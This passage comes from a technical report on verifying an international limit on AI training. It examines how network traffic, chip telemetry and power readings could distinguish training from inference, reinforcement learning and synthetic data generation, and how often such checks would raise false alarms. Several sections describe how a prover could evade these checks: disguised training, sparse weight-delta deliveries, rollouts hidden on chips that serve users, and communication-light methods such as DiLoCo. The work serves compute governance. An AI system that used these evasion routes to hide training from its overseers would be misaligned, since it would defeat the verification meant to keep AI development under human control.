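Periodicity is the regular repetition of bursts. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a burst of gradients arrives about every 10 seconds. Software can find this period without knowing the step time by comparing the traffic record with copies of itself shifted by different numbers of seconds. This comparison, called autocorrelation, gives a value near 1 when the two records line up and near 0 when they are unrelated, so training with regular 10-second steps produces peaks at shifts of 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The traffic counter has to take more than two readings per step to detect the period. Inference can be periodic too, because a model split across chips repeats the same exchanges for every token, but that cycle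 is much shorter than a training step. On links between pods, inference traffic mostly follows the number of users.

A simple measure of symmetry is |out − in| / (out + in), which is 0 for balanced traffic and 1 for one-way traffic. A ring all-reduce scores close to 0, while loading a model or sending a KV cache to the decode servers scores close to 1. A low score doesn't prove that a model is training, because traffic between the experts of a served model is also balanced.

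In training, burst size depends on the number of parameters, so it hardly changes from one step to the next. In inference, it depends on how many tokens the chips are processing, which varies with demand. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* provides formulas that predict inference traffic from the model's design, the length of the text and how the operator splits the work. A verifier could use such formulas to check whether the traffic fits the service the prover declared.

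Building a graph of which machines communicate requires packet headers or separate counts for each port. If every pod serves users on its own, the graph consists of separate clusters, one for each copy of the model. During training, gradient exchange joins the clusters along the same few paths in every step. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's cloud business uses this regularity to find network faults. The company can't inspect its customers' models, so its software infers from periodic bursts which network ports belong to the same training job, then tests only the paths between them.

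The last feature is duration. Loading a model ends after one transfer, while a large training run lasts for weeks or months. Many training jobs are too short to matter for a treaty. Over half of the containers (software packages that each run part of a job) in Alibaba's training cloud last less than an hour, and Liu and colleagues note that customers often use the cheaper containers for debugging and testing. But a verifier who ignored all short jobs could miss a long run that the prover had split into pieces.

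### The two-server experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the simplest of these features, volume, in July 2026. They connected two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, with a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets on this link and reported the totals every 15 seconds. Most of the published curves show five-minute averages, each covering about 20 readings.

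The training workloads were fine-tuning runs of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 3.7B. Both runs used full sharding, so the servers exchanged parameters and gradients in every step. The inference workloads were a text model, an image generator and a video generator. Llama 3.1 8B was also trained with DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for many steps between exchanges.

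| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, Llama 3.1 8B | None most of the time, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation, Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation, Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text generation, Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |

Ordinary training therefore produced 200,000 to 300,000 times as much traffic as text inference. One chart caption gives about 1 GB/s for training, which would make the ratio 100,000. Training produced about 3,000 times as much traffic as image generation.

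Sarbakysh and Moskvin set two alerts, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. The hourly alert is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB in an hour averages only 0.56 MB/s. The image service handled one request every two seconds. If it had sustained its peak rate of 700 kB/s, it would have triggered the hourly alert after 48 minutes without doing anything forbidden. At twice that request rate, its peaks would probably have exceeded 1 MB/s. Every inference job also exceeded the limits once, when the server loaded the model.

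In the DiLoCo test, the servers exchanged updates once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alerts still detected the run easily because its traffic spikes were at least 150 times the 1 MB/s threshold. If the spikes are five-minute averages like the other curves, each one carried 45 to 60 gigabytes, so the whole run contained only about two spikes for the alerts to detect.

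Because the sampling was slow, the charts show a flat line at around 2 GB/s, although the training traffic consisted of short bursts at nearly the full speed of the link. The experiment could therefore test volume but not periodicity. The 1 MB/s alert could also miss short bursts between readings. The hourly total is more robust because the network card counts every byte no matter how often the software reads the counter. A single exchange of eight billion gradients at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes, eight times the hourly allowance.

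Sarbakysh and Moskvin list some limits on how far their results apply. Each inference job fit on one server, so the link carried little more than requests and answers. They did not run any scientific programs or the short experiments that take up much of a developer's computing. The monitoring software ran on machines the prover would control, and they call their version "trivially spoofable". Another weakness is that they chose the thresholds by looking at the same runs they used to demonstrate them. The experiment shows a very large gap between simple workloads, but it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

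### How scientific programs communicate

Data centers also use GPUs for weather models, simulations of molecules and other scientific work. These programs are harder to tell from training than a chat service is, because many of them, like training, repeat a calculation in fixed steps and exchange data after each one.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and gives each processor a patch of the grid. In every time step, the processor calculates each cell's new values from the old values of that cell and its neighbors. For cells at the edge of its patch, it needs values from the processors handling the adjacent patches. A 1,000 by 1,000 patch has a million cells but only about 4,000 along its border, so the processor sends a small share of its data in each exchange. According to *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (2024), each process in the ICON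 weather and climate model exchanges data with between 4 and 10 others.

Ocean models, earthquake simulations and some image-processing programs work in the same way. *Efficient Process-to-Node Mapping Algorithms for Stencil Computations* (2020) describes their traffic as very regular and more or less symmetric. This is also true of gradient exchange, so the communication graph and traffic volume are better for telling the two apart. A grid program links each processor to its neighbors in the simulated space, while in a ring all-reduce each chip sends to one partner and receives from another.

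Fourier transforms, which break a signal or a physical field into waves of different frequencies, produce much heavier traffic. To transform a three-dimensional grid, the processors first work along one direction, with each holding complete lines of data. Every processor then sends a piece of its data to every other, so that each has complete lines in another direction. A grid with 4,096 points on each side, at 16 bytes per point, contains 1.1 terabytes, and nearly all of it crosses the network in each exchange. That is close to the 1.34 terabytes in one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients. If a simulation did this every 10 seconds, its traffic would resemble that of a large training run in volume, rhythm and symmetry.

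Monte Carlo programs, which average the results of many independent random trials, are at the other extreme. *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012) left them out of its tests because they need so little communication. A verifier who looks only at traffic volume could mistake such a program for inference.

| Feature | Ordinary large training | Inference | Scientific programs |
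|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained volume | High between pods | Low between pods, often high inside them | From almost none to as high as training |
| Periodicity | Every step, often seconds | Every token inside a pod; follows demand outside | Every time step |
| Symmetry | Balanced | Balanced inside a copy; one-way for KV caches and model loading | Usually balanced |
| Burst size | Nearly constant | Varies with demand | Constant in many grid programs |
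| Graph | Joins copies of the model | Separate cluster for each copy | Grid neighbors, or all-to-all |
| Duration | Weeks or months | As long as the service runs | Depends on the simulation |

### Identifying programs from their messages

Supercomputer operators also want to know what is running on their machines, for example to find unauthorized programs. Programs on supercomputers mostly communicate through a standard set of commands called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tried to identify programs from logs of these commands.

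Whalen and colleagues had 328 logs from 19 programs, including weather, fusion and molecular simulations. They first compared only the graphs of which processes exchanged messages. When they looked for one run's exact graph inside another's, they recognized 26.6% of pairs from the same program, because a program's graph can change with its input. Comparing recurring patterns of four processes raised this to 79%, with 2.3% false matches, but took days of computing.

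The best method counted how often each process used each type of command, then tested whether the proportions in two runs differed significantly. It correctly matched 92.3% of pairs of runs from the same program and falsely matched 0.5% of pairs from different programs, in under two minutes. It did not use the shape of the graph, which looked alike for many of the programs because they used an all-to-all exchange at some point.

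*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) reports a larger study, which used 1,681 logs from 29 programs. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were each command's type, sender, receiver, number of bytes and number of repetitions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of actual cases it finds), was 88.3%. The score was 95.7% for an atmospheric model but only 72.8% for a materials science program that relies on Fourier transforms.

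Most of the errors confused programs that do the same kind of mathematics, which is encouraging for a verifier, who needs to know the type of work and not the exact program. But the result is hard to apply to network taps for two reasons. The logs came from software inside the programs and recorded each command by name, whereas a tap records packets, from which the verifier would have to infer the commands. The researchers also scored individual commands and divided them at random, so commands from one run could appear in both the training and the test data, and the score might be lower on a new run. Neither study included the training of a language model.

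### Classifiers that use chip telemetry

Chips also report telemetry, including their power use, temperature and memory use. Researchers have tested telemetry on AI workloads much more thoroughly than they have tested network traffic. Telemetry could help a verifier check a suspicion raised by a tap.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) presented an early public dataset for developing classifiers. The researchers ran ten common neural networks for images, language and graphs on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's TX-Gaia cluster and labeled the resulting series of GPU readings, over 17,000 in all, by hand. The labels identify which network was running, whereas a verifier needs to know whether the chips are training at all.

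In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings once per second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. The runs included training, inference, scientific programs, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. From each 30-second window, they calculated 166 features, such as averages, autocorrelations and changes in memory use, and used them as inputs to a random forest.

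The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows as training. Unlike the study with 29 programs, this one never tested the classifier on windows from a run it had trained on. The classifier also reached at least 99% accuracy on GPU models absent from its training data.

Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one GPU and found that 35% had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory access as training. A single average of chip activity could not have separated these from training, so it was essential to measure how activity changed over time. Energy use is a more fundamental difference. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it.

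In the hardest case, the classifier detected about 43% of training that was deliberately disguised by a method it had no examples of. But it still detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, which is more relevant to a treaty on large runs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high multi-GPU detection rate partly to the exchange patterns of training on NVLink. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have picked up these patterns indirectly, for example through power use. Measuring the links directly might add useful information.

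The main weakness of telemetry is that the prover's machines report it. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will protect the readings from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). The verifier would own the probe, so the prover couldn't simply report false values.

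One study used 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including Fourier transforms. Its classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power while the chip updated its weights, a step that inference doesn't have. For some models, the classifier detected as little as 48% of disguised training of an unfamiliar kind, but a rule that looks for this dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

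This experiment used only one GPU, and its inference recordings covered prefill but not decode. Real chat services spend much of their time on decode, so the 97% figure may not hold for them. The dip also occurs within a single chip, so a verifier could not read it from a network cable. The tap can, however, observe the gradient exchange that usually comes just before the dip.

### False alarms across 1,000 pods

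An accuracy of 97% or 98% sounds high, but honest pods will vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 pods once a day, and one of them is secretly training. The classifier catches training 99% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it flags about 10 of the 999 honest pods, and nearly always the dishonest one. The probability that any given alarm is real is

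0.99 / (0.99 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

If each inspection takes two people a full day, the alarms would keep about 22 inspectors busy every day of the year, and they would find nothing on ten out of eleven visits. The table shows how these numbers depend on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate per daily test | False alarms per day | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
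| 3.06% | 31 | 11,200 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 3,650 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 365 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 36 | 91% |

Rahman and Tajdari's rate applies to a 30-second window, but it is used in the first row as if it covered a whole day. A day has 2,880 such windows, so an honest pod would set off about 88 alarms a day if the verifier acted on every one. The verifier therefore has to combine many windows into one decision.

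If the errors are random from day to day, the verifier can cut false alarms from about 3,650 a year to 36 by inspecting a pod only after alarms on two consecutive days. It still has a 98% chance of inspecting the training pod within two days, and the delay matters little for a run that lasts weeks.

Many errors will be systematic. A pod that performs large Fourier transforms may look like training every day, and repeating the same measurement won't correct the mistake. The verifier needs a different kind of evidence, such as a power reading or a recomputed sample of the declared work. After one successful check, it could accept that pattern from that pod until the traffic changes, so ten such pods would need ten inspections in total instead of ten a day.

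A larger forbidden run is also easier to detect. A run spread over 20 pods would raise the number of alarms from about 10 to about 30 on the same day. If false alarms are independent, 30 or more would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a million. The 20 pods would also exchange data with one another in the same rhythm, while false alarms should mostly come from unrelated pods. The verifier could therefore use a sensitive test on each pod but send inspectors only when several connected pods trigger it together. A run that fits inside one pod would not produce this pattern.

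### Tests on production networks

No published test has measured how accurately a classifier can use network traffic to tell training from inference on a production-scale cluster. The closest evidence comes from small systems or from large ones that served a different purpose.

| Research | What it measured | Largest system | Did it separate training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between servers | 2 servers, 4 GPUs | Yes, with fixed thresholds |
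| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip telemetry | 1 server, 8 GPUs | Yes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a power cable | 1 GPU | Yes |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power use of a whole facility | Simulated | Yes, in simulation |
| Liu and colleagues | Traffic bursts at network ports | Over 40,000 GPUs | No |

The simulated facility replaced real power measurements, which were not available. Alibaba's system, by contrast, ran on a production network, where it followed about 2,000 training jobs at once. Between March and August 2024 it found 4,816 network failures, with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall. These fault-detection figures don't measure how often the system would mistake inference for training, because it monitored a cloud that customers used for training. They do show that the periodic traffic pattern of training remains visible in a large data center, even to an operator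 who doesn't know what models its customers are building.

A cloud company could run the missing test without new hardware. Its switches already count bytes, and it could confirm from scheduling records and customers which jobs were training, inference or simulation. If it ran a classifier on several months of ordinary traffic, it could report how many false alarms each pod produced per day and which legal workloads caused them. Negotiators would need both findings to decide how many inspectors a treaty requires.

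## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation

The training traffic described so far comes mostly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of existing text. Developers then usually improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Developers also use finished models to write text, called synthetic data, that helps train other models.

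Reinforcement learning (RL) and synthetic data generation both consist largely of inference. If the example data center's 20,000 chips are generating text, they may be answering users or producing training data for a forbidden model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not work against RL, but they did not test this.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) measured an RL run that trained a 125-billion-parameter model to fix software. Three eight-GPU servers generated the attempts, known as rollouts, and a fourth server trained the model.

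In each rollout, the model reads code, runs commands and edits files over many turns. The commands run in sandboxes (isolated environments) on the same three servers. The system keeps 672 rollouts in progress at once. The generating servers produce these rollouts through ordinary inference, with the same prefill and decode phases as a chat service.

A scorer then grades each rollout. It may be a simple program that tests the repaired code, but *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes scorers that are language models and need substantial GPU resources, which adds more inference.

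Next, the generators send a batch of about 1,024 rollouts to the trainer. The batch contains roughly 39 million tokens, which take up only 78 megabytes at two bytes each. In Yao and He's setup, the generators also send a record of which experts processed each token, so that the trainer can use the same ones. This record takes 960 bytes per token and brings the batch to about 37 gigabytes.

The trainer runs forward and backward passes on the rollouts and updates the weights. Because Yao and He's trainer fits on one server, its gradients never cross a cable between servers. A larger trainer would exchange gradients between servers, but less often than in pre-training. The average RL step took 22.4 minutes, so one exchange per step would produce bursts about 134 times less often than with the 10-second steps assumed earlier.

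Finally, the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes of new weights to the generators, which takes 19 seconds. The generators pause to load them and then continue.

| Route | Data | Amount per step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators to scorer | Text of the rollouts | About 0.1 GB, if the scorer is on another server | 0.08 MB/s |
| Generators to trainer | Tokens and expert records | 37 GB | 28 MB/s |
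| Between training servers | Gradients | None, with only one training server | None |
| Trainer to generators | New weights | 260 GB per delivery | 193 MB/s |

Generation usually takes most of the step. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that it took about 70% on 32 GPUs, while scoring took 5% to 13% and training 21% to 23%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) found a lower share for generation, 49% to 58%, in a small test. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a rollout stage of 12,202 seconds, or 87% of the step, for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. A verifier who checked one of these systems at a random moment would most likely find it doing inference.

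### Distributing new weights

The average traffic from weight deliveries is

B = W × P / T,

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, P is the number of receiving pods and T is the number of seconds between deliveries. For a one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, W is one terabyte.

The example data center has about 113 pods of 176 GPUs. If 80 of them generate rollouts and the rest train, deliveries at Yao and He's interval of 1,344 seconds average 80 × 10¹² / 1,344, or about 60 gigabytes per second in total and 744 megabytes per second for each pod. Kimi K2's figures imply a step of about 3.9 hours, which would reduce the average to 71 megabytes per second per pod. That is still 20 times the 3.5 megabytes of text per second that a pod serving users would exchange.

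Sending new weights from training GPUs to inference GPUs can take only seconds. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports sending Kimi K2's weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for earlier systems. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports transferring several terabytes of weights across thousands of GPUs in about two seconds. A running total of bytes would still include these short bursts.

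In Licker and colleagues' system, the training GPUs write directly into the inference GPUs' memory without involving the software on the receiving servers. That software's logs could therefore omit the transfer, but a tap on the cable would record it.

### Sending only the changes

RL usually changes each weight by a tiny amount. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, and nearly every weight in it changes at every step. The generators use a 16-bit copy with only about two or three significant decimal digits, so rounding erases most of the changes.

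Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseRL-Sync* that about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model changed per update. The result was similar for five varieties of RL. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.6% to 1.2% in the first steps of training six models, and about 2% in later steps for two of them. A trainer can therefore send only the changed weights and their positions, and the generators can reconstruct the full weights exactly.

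| Source | Model and connection | All weights | Changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 106 billion parameters, slow network | 45.6 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Hu and colleagues, projected | 671 billion parameters, slow network | 1,342 GB, nearly 5 minutes | 31 GB, 10.5 seconds |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion parameters, between two cloud regions | 247 GB, 12.5 minutes | 5.8 GB, 23 seconds |
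| Jiang and colleagues | 1 trillion parameters, between two cloud regions | 87.5 minutes | 2.5 to 5 minutes |

The rows for Jiang and colleagues come from stress tests in which 3% to 5% of the weights changed, a larger share than in their real runs. The trillion-parameter model was synthetic and built for the test. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports reductions of more than 100-fold.

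Companies already use this method in production. The coding company Cursor used RL to train Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the changes from each step compressed to "a handful of gigabytes".

At 8 bits, even fewer weights change. Hu and colleagues measured 0.07% in one run. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is about 655 million changed values, or 3.3 gigabytes at one byte for each value and four for its position. The real figure could be higher, because 8-bit formats often apply one scale factor to many weights, and Jiang and colleagues note that a change in that factor can alter all of them.

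If each delivery were 5 gigabytes, a pod would receive an average of 3.7 megabytes per second with 22.4-minute steps, or 0.36 with 3.9-hour steps. The first rate is about equal to the text traffic of a pod serving users, and the second is about a tenth of that traffic. Average volume would then no longer distinguish RL from inference.

Adapters can also make updates small. In LoRA, the trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large weight matrix. For a matrix of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers, a pair with an inner width of 32 contains 448,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original 49 million. Nearly all of the adapter's numbers change at each step, so Hu and colleagues send the whole adapter. Gradient traffic shrinks in the same proportion.

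### What a tap can still observe

Hu and colleagues explain that training becomes less stable when rollouts come from outdated weights, so the generators need regular updates. At the two intervals above, each pod would receive about 64 or 6 updates a day. Operators of ordinary chat services also load new models, but they have little reason to do so several times a day for weeks.

These deliveries go mostly one way. In Yao and He's run, at least 260 gigabytes entered the group of generating servers in each step and about 37 gigabytes went back to the trainer. This traffic scores at least 0.75 on the symmetry measure used earlier, while an all-reduce scores close to 0.

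The timing is less regular than in pre-training. Yao and He's steps took between 19 and 28 minutes, so a search for a fixed period might find only a weak signal. Comparing pods could work better, because every generating pod needs the same update at about the same time, whereas user traffic differs between pods. If 80 pods repeatedly received 5 gigabytes each within the same few minutes, the verifier would have good reason to ask for an explanation, even if the average volume was low.

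The pause to load new weights could be a second sign. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that also clears the KV cache at each update, so unfinished rollouts need a new prefill. Taps inside the pods might record decode traffic stopping everywhere at once, then the larger transfers of prefill. Jiang and colleagues' design for asynchronous RL, in which generation and training overlap, shortens the pause by collecting the whole update before interrupting generation.

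The trainer may still produce ordinary gradient traffic. By the earlier estimate, one pod of 176 GPUs would need almost two years to perform 10²⁵ operations. An RL run with that much gradient work would have to spread its trainer over several pods to finish sooner, and taps between those pods could record the exchanges. A small trainer that substantially improves an existing model would be harder to detect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this case among the questions that need investigation.

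Rollouts normally stay within the developer's own systems, so pods that only generate them would send few answers to users. But those systems may span more than one building. Cursor ran inference for Composer 2's training on clusters in the United States and Europe, which downloaded the weight changes from shared cloud storage. Such a system has no direct connection between trainer and generators to tap, but the weight changes would appear in traffic on the storage network or the facility's outside links.

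### Rollouts on chips that serve users

A pod that serves real customers may also be doing RL. In *ROSE* (2026), Gao, Zhao and colleagues replayed a day of requests from a production service on eight GPUs and found that the chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Their system uses the idle capacity for rollouts and gives priority to user requests. It trained 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of GPUs, while meeting the service's response-time targets.

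Rollouts and customer requests can also run on the same software. The Laguna report describes a single inference library that handles both. Cursor goes further and trains Composer 2 with copies of the tools in its product, on the same computing platform that runs its customers' coding agents. A close match between training and use makes the model better at its job, but it also leaves a traffic classifier with little to distinguish a rollout from a customer's request.

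Scher and Thiergart worry that a state might deliberately obscure the difference between training and inference. In these examples, companies already blur it for ordinary commercial reasons. But the GPUs in ROSE still need fresh weights for the model in training, which may differ from the model that serves users. Repeated weight deliveries to a pod whose declared model has not changed would therefore remain suspicious.

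### Synthetic data generation

Synthetic data generation is harder to detect than RL because it lacks the loop that makes RL detectable. The model's weights stay the same, so the chips load them only once. The chips produce no gradients, and the finished text stays in storage until another model trains on it, perhaps months later and in a different data center.

The text takes up little space. At the speed of DeepSeek's service, a 144-GPU decode unit would generate about 266,000 tokens per second, or 23 billion a day. If all 113 pods in the example did this, they would write 2.6 trillion tokens a day. At two bytes each, that is 5.2 terabytes a day, or an average of 60 megabytes per second for the whole facility. A storage tap could measure this stream, but a legitimate service might produce a similar one by storing its users' conversations.

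One possible check, inferred from the traffic estimates, is to compare the number of tokens a pod generates (G) with the number that reach users (D). The unexplained share is 1 − D/G.

The verifier could estimate D, the tokens delivered, from the facility's outgoing traffic, at about 200 bytes for each separately sent token. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, it could estimate G, the tokens generated, from the expert traffic inside the pod, at about 11.5 megabytes per token. Suppose the taps on a decode unit record 3.06 terabytes of expert traffic per second, while 13.3 megabytes per second of its output leaves the building. The pod is generating about 266,000 tokens per second and delivering about 66,500, so 75% of the generated tokens are unexplained.

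An honest operator serving users could produce the same gap. Many models generate long chains of reasoning that users never receive. With nine hidden tokens for each visible one, 90% of the generated tokens would be unexplained. Users also don't receive the commands that agents send to tools inside the data center, or the output of developers' own tests.

Speculative decoding, in which a small component predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, adds another error. With three predicted tokens, the main model processes four positions per pass. Yao and He's system kept an average of 2.55 tokens per pass, so a count of generated tokens based on expert traffic would be 57% too high.

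The comparison would be more useful between pods that serve the same declared model. If users' requests are spread evenly, the pods should have similar unexplained shares, and a pod that delivers almost nothing would stand out. Time of day could also help, since a pod that stays fully busy while demand is low must be doing something else.

A prover could also inflate the number of delivered tokens, so the verifier would need evidence that the recipients are real customers. At best, the verifier could use the comparison to find pods devoted to data generation and ask what they are producing. The verifier could not reliably use it to detect a modest amount of data generation mixed into a busy service, or to tell training data from legal internal work.

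### Rules written around pre-training

Little public evidence shows how developers divide their computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a 2025 analysis by Denain and Wu for the claim that a significant amount of chip use goes to experiments rather than final training runs. That claim doesn't give separate shares for RL and synthetic data. The measurements of RL systems show how time is divided within a step, but not how much of a developer's total computing goes to RL.

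Generation's share of compute also depends on the unit of measurement. In Yao and He's run, generation occupied 24 of the 32 GPUs, or 75%. But training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, and the system generated about 1.36 rollouts for each one it trained on, so generation accounted for only about 1.36 / (1.36 + 3), or 31%, of the arithmetic. A treaty that excluded rollouts would therefore leave out less than a third of this run if compute were measured in operations, but three quarters if it were measured in chip-hours.

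*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a revoked US reporting rule set at 10²⁶ and British proposals. All of them apply to training and place no obligations on inference. Ansari considers such thresholds useful for an initial screening of models but insufficient alone, because developers can also gain capability by using more compute when a model runs.

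A legal definition of training can include some inference. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, for example, counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward a model's training compute. A treaty could adopt the same definition, but the verifier would then have to find out which model each batch of generated text helped to train, and couldn't learn that from traffic metadata.

A limit on pre-training alone would be easier to check, but it would leave developers free to improve existing models through post-training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that post-training is well suited to groups of chips with slow connections. Results so far are mixed. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained this way, seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues note that the cause may be some other aspect of its training.

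Negotiators could also base a rule on the delivery of new weights, the event that taps record best. The prover would have to declare every change to the weights on more than a certain number of chips, whether it came as a full model, a set of changed values or an adapter. An undeclared delivery would then be a violation even if the verifier could not prove that the chips were doing RL. Such a rule would not cover synthetic data generation. The verifier would also still have to check the declared RL, which is harder to rerun than pre-training because, as Baker and colleagues note, the model generates its own training data along the way.

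## Training methods that communicate rarely

The pre-training traffic estimates so far assume that copies of a model combine their gradients at every step. In low-communication training, each group of chips works alone for tens or hundreds of steps between exchanges. Researchers developed these methods for training across distant sites with slow connections, but the methods also weaken the clearest signal a network tap can record.

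### From periodic averaging to DiLoCo

The simplest method is local training with periodic averaging, an idea that goes back to the 1990s. Every group starts from the same weights and trains its own copy of the model on different text for H steps. The groups then average their weights and continue from the result. Each exchange sends about as much data as a gradient all-reduce, since both send one number per parameter, but it happens only once every H steps.

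The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so their average can be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys. The point halfway between them may be on top of the hill that separates the valleys.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", handles drift better by using two optimizers. In the inner steps, each group trains normally. After H steps, group m subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with:

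Δₘ = θ_shared − θₘ.

The groups average these differences, and an outer optimizer treats the average as a gradient. It updates the shared weights with momentum, so each update includes part of the previous ones. All the groups then continue from the new shared weights. Without momentum, and with an outer step size of one, this would be plain averaging of the groups' weights.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. Eight groups that exchanged updates every 500 steps trained a 150-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Lengthening the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

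### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but each exchange still needs as much bandwidth as an ordinary one because the groups send the whole update at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) split the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them in turn. The groups kept training while a fragment was in transit and sent each value in 4 bits. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, total traffic fell from 4,418 terabytes to 11, with no loss of quality.

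In both versions, a slow or broken group holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence. Each group sends its fragments to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer combines the fragments that arrive in time and sends back the result. In a simulation of a five-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

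*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same kind of connection.

### Compressed updates in Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and up to 20 groups contributed to each update. Each group held a full copy of the model, typically on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

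After training alone for 30 steps, a group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update. Each took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. This averages 14 bits for every 64 parameters, 146 times less than sending every parameter in 32 bits. The group added most of what it left out to its next update, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send. Without such a method, strong compression can ruin a model. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, sending values in 4 bits raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.09%, but sending them in 2 bits raised it by 32%.

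These figures imply that each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes. In each cycle of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, a group uploaded its own update and downloaded up to 19 others (38 gigabytes). Averaged over the whole cycle, it sent about 1.6 megabytes per second and received up to about 30. The reported upload limit of 110 megabits per second doesn't fit this estimate, because uploading 2 gigabytes at that rate would take 145 seconds, longer than the 70 seconds of communication. The limit may have applied to each GPU.

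The table also includes larger tests of DiLoCo by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*.

| Method | Largest model | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in traffic | Quality against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 0.4 billion | 8 | 500 | 500-fold | Slightly better |
| DiLoCo, 2025 | 10 billion | 1 to 8 | 30 | Over 100-fold | Better with two groups at the largest sizes |
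| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 2 | 100 | 400-fold | Equal at 1 billion |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 | 24 | About 240-fold, simulated | 64.1% against 64.4% on benchmarks |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | About 4,400-fold in data sent | No controlled comparison |

### Average bandwidth

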